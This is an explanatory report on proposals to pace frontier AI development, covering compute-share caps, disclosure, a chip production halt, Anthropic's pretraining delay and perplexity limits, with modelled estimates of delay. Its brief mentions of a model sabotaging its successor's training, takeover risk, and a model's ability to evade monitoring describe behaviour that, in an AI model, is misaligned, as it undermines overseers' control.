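Another option is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. This would slow progress only slightly while models contribute little to research, but much more once they do most of it. The rule might therefore be acceptable to people who don't expect AI to speed up its own development, since they would expect it to have almost no effect. The public would also probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, and any attempt by a model to sabotage its successor's training would be delayed. Under the proposal, the government would choose either this rule or the floors.

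In the long run they would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below 1% a month. They acknowledge that this is an enormous risk by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They get to 1% by assuming that racing ahead carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover and that good regulation could cut this to 40% without letting China overtake. The numbers are illustrative. This limit would reward safer methods as well as slower ones, but it depends on the assessors' judgement, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of compute, by contrast, would apply equally to every frontier company.

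The team disagrees on whether to start aggressive limits now. All of them would start by the time AI fully automates software engineering, for which their median forecasts range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, they suggest trials, especially of a floor of 5% to 20% for published safety research.

### Logging, classifying and disclosing

All these rules depend on someone knowing how the chips are used. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies regularly publish figures on how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify them.

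A company would first log every job run on its chips in a database. Each entry would record how many chip-hours the job took and, depending on the type of job, details such as who ran it, which model and data it used, and whether its results were used in training. The entry could also include transcripts of what a model did.

Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs. Any job that helps capabilities, even slightly, would count as capabilities work, including safety research that also improves capabilities. The category would cover experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering data, training, and any internal use of models to support these. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit and estimate how much of its fleet was idle because machines were broken, kept as spares or not yet running.

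Finally, it would publish the totals. The table shows an invented example from the proposal, before and after the company cuts its capabilities share to 20%.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder, which counts towards the capabilities share, is customer use that the company later trains on. Research has a larger share in the "before" column than in OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025, so the column may exaggerate how much a typical company would have to move.

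Disclosure alone wouldn't slow AI development, so Larsen and Dean would add a share cap, for example 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to put in place Plan A or MIRI's proposed treaty. Disclosure would also help enforce other kinds of limit, because a company can evade almost any rule by using chips that nobody knows about. Even without a law, a company that wanted to slow down could use disclosure to prove to its competitors that it had, which might persuade some of them to follow. The proposal was written quickly, and Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

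### A hard cap with a tax below it

The June essay, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes limiting research compute by amount rather than by percentage. Each company could use up to a set number of operations a year for research and development, including failed runs. Below that limit, it would pay a tax that rises with its use, starting at a level of use high enough to exempt small companies. A separate limit would apply to each training run.

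A cap is safer than a tax if danger appears suddenly once models pass some level of ability. If the harm grows gradually, as job losses might, a tax lets the most valuable research continue and discourages the rest. But a tax weakens over time, because companies will pay more for research compute as each unit of it achieves more. The limit on single runs stops a company from using its whole allowance on one enormous model. Without that limit, a company would have plenty of room to do so, since final training runs take only about a tenth of research compute, according to an estimate from one laboratory in one year.

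Unlike a share cap, a fixed cap doesn't loosen as the fleet grows. But it gives a company a reason to split into several smaller ones, each with its own allowance, so regulators would have to add up the compute of related firms. It also holds back the leaders while followers catch up, and having more companies near the frontier creates more places where something can go wrong. The essay suggests raising a company's cap if it can show that it would manage faster progress safely, which would give companies a commercial reason to do safety research.

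### Customers, revenue and room to adjust

Supporters of all these plans want people to keep using AI. While customers are short of compute, companies could probably sell them most of the compute they stopped using for research, so a training cap is far easier to tolerate than a halt in chip production.

A training cap strict enough to matter would surely cost investors money, though nobody has carefully modelled how much. They pay for data centres partly because they expect better models to run in them, and the June essay notes that several years of strict limits would reduce demand for chips and slow hardware progress. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as big as dismantling the chip industry would.

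A regulator can also change a percentage cap on training much faster than a country can reopen a factory. The June essay argues that preparation works best shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study systems close to the ones they worry about. Nobody knows in advance when that period will come, so a government does better with a limit it can tighten gradually. Astral Codex Ten adds that agreements decay, which is another reason not to stop completely. The START nuclear treaties lasted for decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to the suspension of the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. If a pause is only temporary, people need to get something done during it.

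Finally, America could limit training without controlling factories in Taiwan or lithography machines in the Netherlands. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. Companies racing each other have a coordination problem, and governments exist partly to solve such problems. He thinks a company whose failure could kill everyone should have to meet safety standards at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. Only the domestic plans have this advantage. Plan A, like a production halt, needs inspectors in both countries' chip factories, although its inspectors would track the chips rather than stop their production.

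### Telling capabilities work from safety work

A regulator who limits capabilities research has to distinguish it from safety research, but the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. Companies also know far more about their own work than any inspector does. The proposed solution is to check whether companies publish their research instead of judging its purpose. If a company had to publish the code and results from the compute it set aside for safety, it would pay the whole cost of any capabilities research it did with that compute but share the benefit with every competitor.

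That reduces the incentive without removing it. It may also make published safety experiments less useful, because a company that fears leaking its best methods may run them on older or simpler systems. The proposal would start with a floor of 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and let auditors approve exceptions before raising it to 25%. Even then, its modelling assumes that the safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, doubling the effective capabilities share.

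Larsen and Dean's rule, which treats all mixed work as capabilities research, leaves less room for evasion. But it puts much of safety research under the cap, where it has to compete with work that earns money. A company with only 15% to allocate might well cut the safety projects first. The best design may combine a strict definition for the cap with a separate, published allowance for safety.

Companies could also report research compute as compute used to serve customers. A regulator can estimate research compute by subtracting customer use from the company's total compute, but the estimate will be wrong if the company misreports customer use. The limit on single runs helps because a huge training run is hard to disguise. But thousands of small experiments, which produce much of the progress in algorithms, are easier to hide.

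### Rivals who do not join

If only America limits its companies, China can keep advancing. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so its progress would slow too. Scher and colleagues, who give less weight to this effect, estimate six months. Either way, limits in America alone could last a year or so at most before China caught up, and America could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. American companies also can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. Slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the lead.

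Carlsmith questions the assumption that a rival will always rush to build superintelligence. In his hypothetical example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too. If it isn't, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that. Each side then does best by matching the other, so a credible offer to slow down can change what the rival does. Carlsmith adds that this logic fails if a leader doesn't believe in the danger, because that leader will rush regardless.

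Even if China agreed to a deal, the two sides would have to settle what it prohibits. In Plan A's story, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that it might be able to build an AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data, and governments disagree about whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives governments no procedure for settling such disputes short of its final threat, destroying each other's data centres. Negotiators could add a procedure, but it would need to work quickly, because a promising method could spread while governments argued.

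### The reception in Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China. The same weekend, President Xi used the BRICS summit in New Delhi to promote a Chinese-led network for open-source AI in developing countries. Hsiao (2026) also reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive who had proposed pacing AI development conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be possible.

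The rejection hurts every plan that needs federal action, including a production halt, but it may not be final. At the same time, Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting, and it advised readers not to count them out. The economics writer James Pethokoukis, who favours continued progress, is also sceptical. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026), he expects little from government because of the record of social media regulation, AI's potential benefits, political polarisation, competition with China, and the administration's inability to carry out a major governance effort. Yet he had written that same week that fear of self-improving AI might lead to a slowdown.

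Some of the work can go ahead without action by either president. The AI Futures Project thinks agreements between companies, or laws in individual states, might be enough for some of its measures, and companies could start logging and disclosing their compute immediately. Staying under a cap voluntarily is harder, because a company that cuts its research to 15% falls behind any competitor that doesn't.

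## How much a production halt slows capabilities

A production halt would slow AI progress very little at first. Developers would still have all their existing chips, and for about a year they could keep enlarging their training runs by moving chips from other work. After that they would have to rely on better methods, which researchers find more slowly when they have no extra compute for experiments. By a rough calculation, AI would progress about as much in the first five years of a halt as it would in sixteen to twenty months without one. That assumes AI doesn't take over the research in the meantime.

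### Moving chips into training

Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. If a developer splits its chips evenly between serving customers and research, and uses a tenth of the research chips for final runs, those runs use only 5% of its chips. In principle, it could make them twenty times as large without buying more chips.

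An AI company that put all its chips into final training runs would have no customers and no experiments, so it wouldn't go that far. But if it took back half the chips that serve customers and raised final runs' share of its research compute from 10% to 30%, final runs would get 4.5 times as much compute as before, and experiments would get slightly more. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, so that increase equals about eleven months of normal growth.

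Epoch AI estimated that such shifting could sustain fivefold growth for another one to two years, assuming that fleets kept growing, but more slowly. If fleets doubled every year, shifting would have to supply only the remaining factor of 2.5. If fleets stopped growing, shifting would have to supply the whole factor of five, and the same reserve would run out after seven to fourteen months.

The leading developers could also take chips from everyone else. The five best-equipped had about 38% of the running stock at the end of 2025, and doubling that share would cover another five months. Some chips are already changing hands this way. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Under a halt, prices would probably rise much further, because a company could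 gain chips only if another gave them up.

Developers can't easily move all their inference chips to research. Cloud companies run some of the inference for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may be unable to use that capacity for research. Developers also need the revenue from serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Moving all the inference compute to research would have increased research compute by two thirds, at the cost of $4.5 billion in revenue.

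### How long the chips last

A production halt would remove most of the reason to retire chips early. Companies usually replace chips well before they break because new ones do more work for the same electricity. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that in a data centre with a fixed power supply, an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to earn several times as much. For recent designs, the median time between a chip's release and its last use in a frontier training run is 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI. During a halt, owners could still replace their oldest chips with any new ones in storage, but once those ran out they would keep running what they had.

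The best public record of how long such chips survive comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years. *SSH-Net* (2026), a study that predicts GPU failures, uses cleaned records for 19,319 of Titan's chips and counts a first failure in 4,220 of those chips (22%), an average of about 3.5% a year. A failure was either a lost connection to the machine or a memory error too large to correct. Survival depended heavily on cooling. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the survival curves as showing that over 95% of the chips in the coolest part of each cabinet lasted three years.

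Today's chips may fail more often than Titan's did, because they run hotter. SpaceDaily reports that Meta found a failure rate of 9% a year while training its Llama models. If every failure were permanent, 62% of the chips would still work after five years at Meta's rate, and 84% at Titan's. But engineers can repair some failures. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) describes three rounds of rework on Titan's GPUs, two of them on the mechanical assembly. During a halt on chip production, factories could still make boards and connectors for repairs.

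Large training runs also need spare chips to replace those that fail partway through. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) uses two and a half years of error data from a newer machine to project that large systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity for this. Under a halt, the spares would have to come from the fixed stock. The usable stock would therefore shrink by a few percent a year, which is small next to the 2.5-fold annual growth that the halt would prevent.

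### A model of compute and progress

Once developers have moved all the chips they can, further progress depends mainly on how quickly methods improve on a fixed amount of hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a simple model that measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. An AI model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

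The model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

C is the compute used in training, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments speeds up research, and β sets how much harder new improvements become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

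A grows at a steady rate only when growth in E^λ exactly cancels growth in A^β. If E grows faster than that, research speeds up until the growing difficulty offsets the extra growth in E, and if E grows more slowly, research slows down until the two balance again. In the long run, therefore, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, the long-run growth rates of C, E, A and effective compute are all proportional to the growth rate of total research compute.

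Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. At that value, if research compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency grows about 3.7-fold and effective compute about fifteenfold. They also find that the time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a power of about 0.45. Fifteenfold growth therefore makes the time horizon 3.4 times longer each year, close to the observed doubling every seven months. If research compute only doubles each year, all of these quantities take twice as long to double, which is nearly fourteen months for the time horizon.

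Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of a slowdown using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. In their projection, AI that can do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. This case is much milder than a production halt, since OpenAI's compute keeps growing throughout.

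The evidence for the model is fairly thin. Compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which many theories could explain, and nobody has yet observed a slowdown in compute that would distinguish between them. Whitfill and colleagues checked one assumption, that a given percentage increase in training compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. They compared different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because methods stay roughly the same within each family while compute varies. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently Meta and Alibaba had balanced model size against data.

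The largest models fell slightly below the line, which could mean that returns to compute diminish. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, the delay to week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

The basic model also leaves out researchers, so compute is the only limit on progress. When Whitfill and colleagues add staff, with OpenAI's headcount growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute stops growing, the same equation implies that progress would slow in the long run to about a tenth of its old rate, with the time horizon doubling about every five years.

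### What happens when compute stops growing

Whitfill and colleagues don't work out the case of zero growth, but it follows from their second equation. If E is constant, the growth rate of A depends only on A, and the solution is:

A = A₀ × (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β)

A₀ is efficiency at the start of the halt, g₀ is its growth rate at that moment, and t is the number of years since. Efficiency keeps rising, but as a power of time instead of exponentially. If β is 1, it gains the same absolute amount every year, so each year's gain is a smaller percentage than the last.

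The paper writes the second equation as dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, and dividing both sides by A gives the form used here. The solution agrees with the long-run rule, by which A stops growing when E does, because the percentage growth rate falls towards zero over time. But the rule describes only the growth rate's eventual value. When compute grows quickly, the rate settles within months, so ignoring the transition causes little error. After a halt it settles much more slowly, and the improvements researchers make in the meantime matter.

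Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. They give only the ratio of λ to β, so the table shows results for two values of β, with efficiency as a multiple of its level when the halt began.

| Years into the halt | If the old trend continued | Halt, β = 1 | Halt, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
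| 2 | 12 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 525 | 7.3 | 17 |
| 10 | 276,000 | 14 | 53 |

If a developer also increases its training compute 4.5-fold by moving chips, and does so within the first year, its time horizon grows that year by about as much as it would in eleven months of normal progress. Over the next four years it gains only another five to nine months' worth, which gives the total of sixteen to twenty months in five years. If 9% of the chips failed each year, that total would fall by about two months, or slightly more once the effect on experiments is included.

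These figures use the basic model, which leaves out researchers. More staff would raise them somewhat, and diminishing returns to compute would lower them. But under reasonable changes to the numbers, progress should still be nearly normal in the first year and then slow sharply, because developers use up their reserve of movable chips while research gets harder.

### Better methods may need bigger runs

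The model treats algorithmic efficiency as a single number that applies equally to large and small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that efficiency gains differ with the size of the run. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period, and found that the inventions together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

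Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing efficiency gain appears only at larger scale. They compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this trend holds up to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the transformer would give a 352-fold reduction in compute. Another 3.7-fold reduction comes from a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, which also helps more in large runs. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain that they reconstruct.

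If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of what looked like steady progress in algorithms came from developers using the same algorithms in ever larger runs. A halt would end that part once developers had moved all the chips they could into training. The table above would then overstate progress, because its figures have efficiency improving at the same rate regardless of run size. The researchers themselves say that limits on chip supply may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

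However, the transformer didn't need years of growth to become useful. By their estimate, it already cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 budgets, and today's runs are far larger. A similar invention in the third year of a halt would bring most of its benefit at once, because developers would still have enough chips to use it at today's scale. They would lose the extra benefit that later growth would have added. Progress under a halt would therefore be uneven, with long slow periods and perhaps an occasional jump.

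The study also extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier model. The result is sensitive to the slope for LSTMs. The study stops at 2023 and covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. It leaves out the later move to models that reason before answering, which was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute by one estimate it cites.

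Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reviewed past advances and tested several on a model of 165 million parameters. Three that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, so researchers can still find some improvements without large runs. But he attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to methods that need a lot of compute. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hadn't slowed even though few runs reach frontier scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. But leading companies would keep their H100s under a production halt and could go on running experiments of that size for as long as the chips lasted, so his reply supports a halt less than it may seem to.

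### What Chinese developers have done with fewer chips

The closest thing to a real test comes from China, where American export controls have limited developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. AI Futures Project estimates that China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. If America has 72%, as its share of recent chip deliveries suggests, it has six times as much as China. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, that puts China about two years behind in compute. But AI Futures Project estimates that China's best models trail the American frontier by only about seven months on a combined index of benchmarks.

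DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, shows how much efficiency can reduce the chip time needed for training. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s, eleven times as many. Josephson credits DeepSeek's efficiency to several improvements in method, and notes that the ones that helped most work best at large scale.

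China's success also comes partly from copying American methods and training on the answers of American models. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. A company that copies should need fewer experiments and so use more of its research compute for final training runs. Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax's spending fits this pattern but Z.ai's doesn't, and that three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.

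The Chinese evidence is more informative about followers than about leaders, because under a global halt developers at the frontier would have nobody to copy. Followers could probably keep closing in on a frontier that had slowed down. A global halt would also stop everyone's stock of chips from growing, whereas China's has kept growing through its own production, chips bought before the rules tightened, smuggling and rented computers abroad. China's progress does count against the idea that progress needs ever more of the best chips, but a seven-month lag doesn't mean that cutting the whole world's compute to a sixth would delay progress by only seven months.

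### A takeoff with a tenth of the chips

If the stock of chips would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, freezing it leaves it at a tenth of its expected size after two and a half years. At threefold growth, this takes 2.1 years. An analysis from July 2026 estimates how much a tenfold shortage would slow a takeoff, the period in which AI improves from automating research to superintelligence. It compares a developer whose research compute stays fixed during the takeoff with one that loses nine tenths of its compute at the start and then stays at that level. The second developer's takeoff lasts about six times as long in the median simulation, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

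The slowdown is less than tenfold because the developer can make up for some of the missing hardware with better software. The analysis treats training as one continuous run, in which capability builds up at a rate equal to compute multiplied by software efficiency. A new algorithm makes later training more productive, but it can't improve the training a model has already had. To benefit from the algorithm, the developer has to use more compute, and only a tenth as much is available.

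Call the slowdown N. To reach the same capability N times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, the developer needs software that is 10/N times better than its better-equipped rival had at that point. Finding software that good is harder, by a factor of (10/N)^β. The developer also has fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers, which cut its research effort by some factor r. Together these give:

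N = r × (10/N)^β, or N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If software barely gets harder to improve, β is close to zero and the slowdown is r. If it gets harder very quickly, the developer can't compensate and the slowdown approaches a factor of ten. Polls of AI researchers suggest that cutting compute for experiments tenfold would reduce research effort about 2.5-fold, so r is about 2.5. If β is 1, the slowdown is then about a factor of five.

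The developer in this analysis loses its chips overnight, whereas a production halt would let it keep the chips it has. The result therefore applies to a halt only if those chips are compared with the larger stock the developer would otherwise have had later. Suppose that without a halt, a takeoff would have begun two and a half years from now and lasted a year. With a halt, the developer would take longer to reach the start of the takeoff, which would then last perhaps six years on today's chips. The true ratio between the two durations would probably be higher, because without a halt the stock would also have kept growing during the one-year takeoff.

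### If AI does the research

All these estimates would understate progress if AI could greatly speed up research on existing chips. The basic Whitfill model rules this out by assuming that only compute drives research. Whitfill and colleagues say the model applies only until such a "software-only singularity" begins.

A rough estimate can start from their version with human staff, which assigns labour 67% of the weight in research and experiment compute the rest. If AI supplies the labour instead, and the number of AI researchers who fit on the frozen chips rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, each improvement makes room for more researchers. This offsets about 64% of the growing difficulty of research, so progress still slows down, but less. With β at 1, efficiency after five years is about 26 times its starting level instead of 7. For progress to speed up, each doubling of efficiency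 would have to triple the effective amount of research labour.

More copies of the same AI model wouldn't be enough to accelerate progress without more compute, but better models might be. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives most weight to "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and learn more from each experiment. If AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, progress can accelerate on existing compute. In other simulations, the takeoff fizzles out and AI needs more hardware to reach superintelligence. The forecasting model's creators trust its predictions of how fast a takeoff goes less than its predictions of when one begins.

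Present systems may be approaching the starting point. AI Futures Project reports early results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of research taste, though only on tasks whose answers the testers could check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated in the same update that AI doubles the speed of software engineers at leading companies. Other estimates range from almost no effect to a fourfold speedup. Kokotajlo expects the gain over unaided work to double every five months, and thinks a twentyfold speedup would mean coding is fully automated. On those figures, full automation would come around spring 2028.

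How much a halt slows capabilities depends heavily on when it starts. In one trial of the project's model, coding became fully automated in 2030 if compute kept growing. Stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delayed this to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 caused a delay of only a year, because developers were already close and the first year of a halt changes little. The 2029 halt also lengthened the step from automated coding to superintelligence from sixteen months to four years. If Kokotajlo's newer figures are right, a halt at the start of 2027 would come little more than a year before full automation, so the one-year delay is the better guide to its effect on that date.

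## How much a training cap slows capabilities

A training cap can delay dangerous AI by a few days or by more than a year, depending on what it covers. Larsen and Dean point out that anything that slows AI development must either reduce an input (training compute, experiment compute, or human and automated labour) or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. Many proposed caps reduce only one input, so developers can make up much of the loss with the others.

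### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said the company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

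That describes how much the delay hurts Anthropic in the race, which is a poor guide to how much it slows AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is so small because research continues during those six weeks. Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments, use their AI models to write code, and improve finished base models through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The postponed run can then use every method they have found since November, so the new model should be somewhat better than the one it replaces. The main loss is probably that researchers wait longer for the new model's help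 with their work.

Besides postponing one run, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to RogerDearnaley's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post that reproduces Amodei's announcement. The move reduces a second input to capabilities research, and the two to three days cover only the postponed run.

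Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei would like a law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's figures for both waiting periods are much larger than for the pretraining delay, although all are medians of wide distributions.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
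|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland considers generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model separately and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay can be longer than the wait because researchers have to wait for each new model before they can use it to help build the next one. The delay is limited because they can keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly worse.

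### Cutting the share of compute for research

Larsen and Dean's 15% share cap would do far more, because it covers all capabilities research. They roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. The cap would work as they intend only if companies report all their compute and can't get much capability out of the chips they assign to customers and safety.

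A simple calculation suggests that a year is about right. The company in Larsen and Dean's illustrative disclosure uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Cutting this to 15% leaves it with 23% of the research compute it would otherwise have had for as long as the cap lasts. Because its fleet keeps growing, the company still reaches each level of research compute, but a fixed amount of time later than it would have without the cap. The delay is 16 months if fleets grow threefold a year and 19 months if they grow 2.5-fold.

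A capped company's AI models at first fall behind by less than its compute does, because the company keeps all the methods it already knows. In the basic model from Whitfill and colleagues, in which research depends only on compute, the delay starts at eight to ten months, about half the compute lag. It then grows towards the full lag of 16 to 19 months as the company discovers new methods more slowly. The true delay could be shorter, since a share cap doesn't reduce the number of human researchers. The company could also protect its largest training runs by raising their share of research compute from a tenth to 43%, but it would then have far fewer chips for experiments.

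A training cap set at a fixed percentage sets a company back only once. Halting chip production slows capabilities much less at first, but it stops the growth in research compute for as long as the halt lasts.

### Limits on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would limit how good a model may become in pretraining instead of how much compute goes into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm, also called the pretraining loss:

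log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A lower training cap is better. Developers would agree on levels that none would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete milestone.

One clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a limit on operations is that better pretraining methods don't weaken it. A developer that finds a more efficient method reaches the limit with less compute, but still has to stop there. One commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, since efficiency gains seem to drive much of the recent acceleration.

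A training cap would also limit pretraining, which is now improving quickly. OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models on a test set taken from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki says that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, moving from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. He doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

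Perplexity limits have a large gap because they don't restrict reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan presents his company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most obvious is that loss doesn't capture anything a model learns after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the losses and the scores on Anthropic's capability index.

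| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, which is the weaker model on this index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same effect on a smaller scale, with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the industry had adopted GPT-4's loss as its limit in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of the progress it made up to late 2025.

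Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate a model's perplexity by changing how they compose their training or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might not be able to tell whether a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once is cheating or doing research.

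Kaplan also objects that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related concern from Anthropic, that companies could use the time to find better ways to train. This would build up overhang. Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

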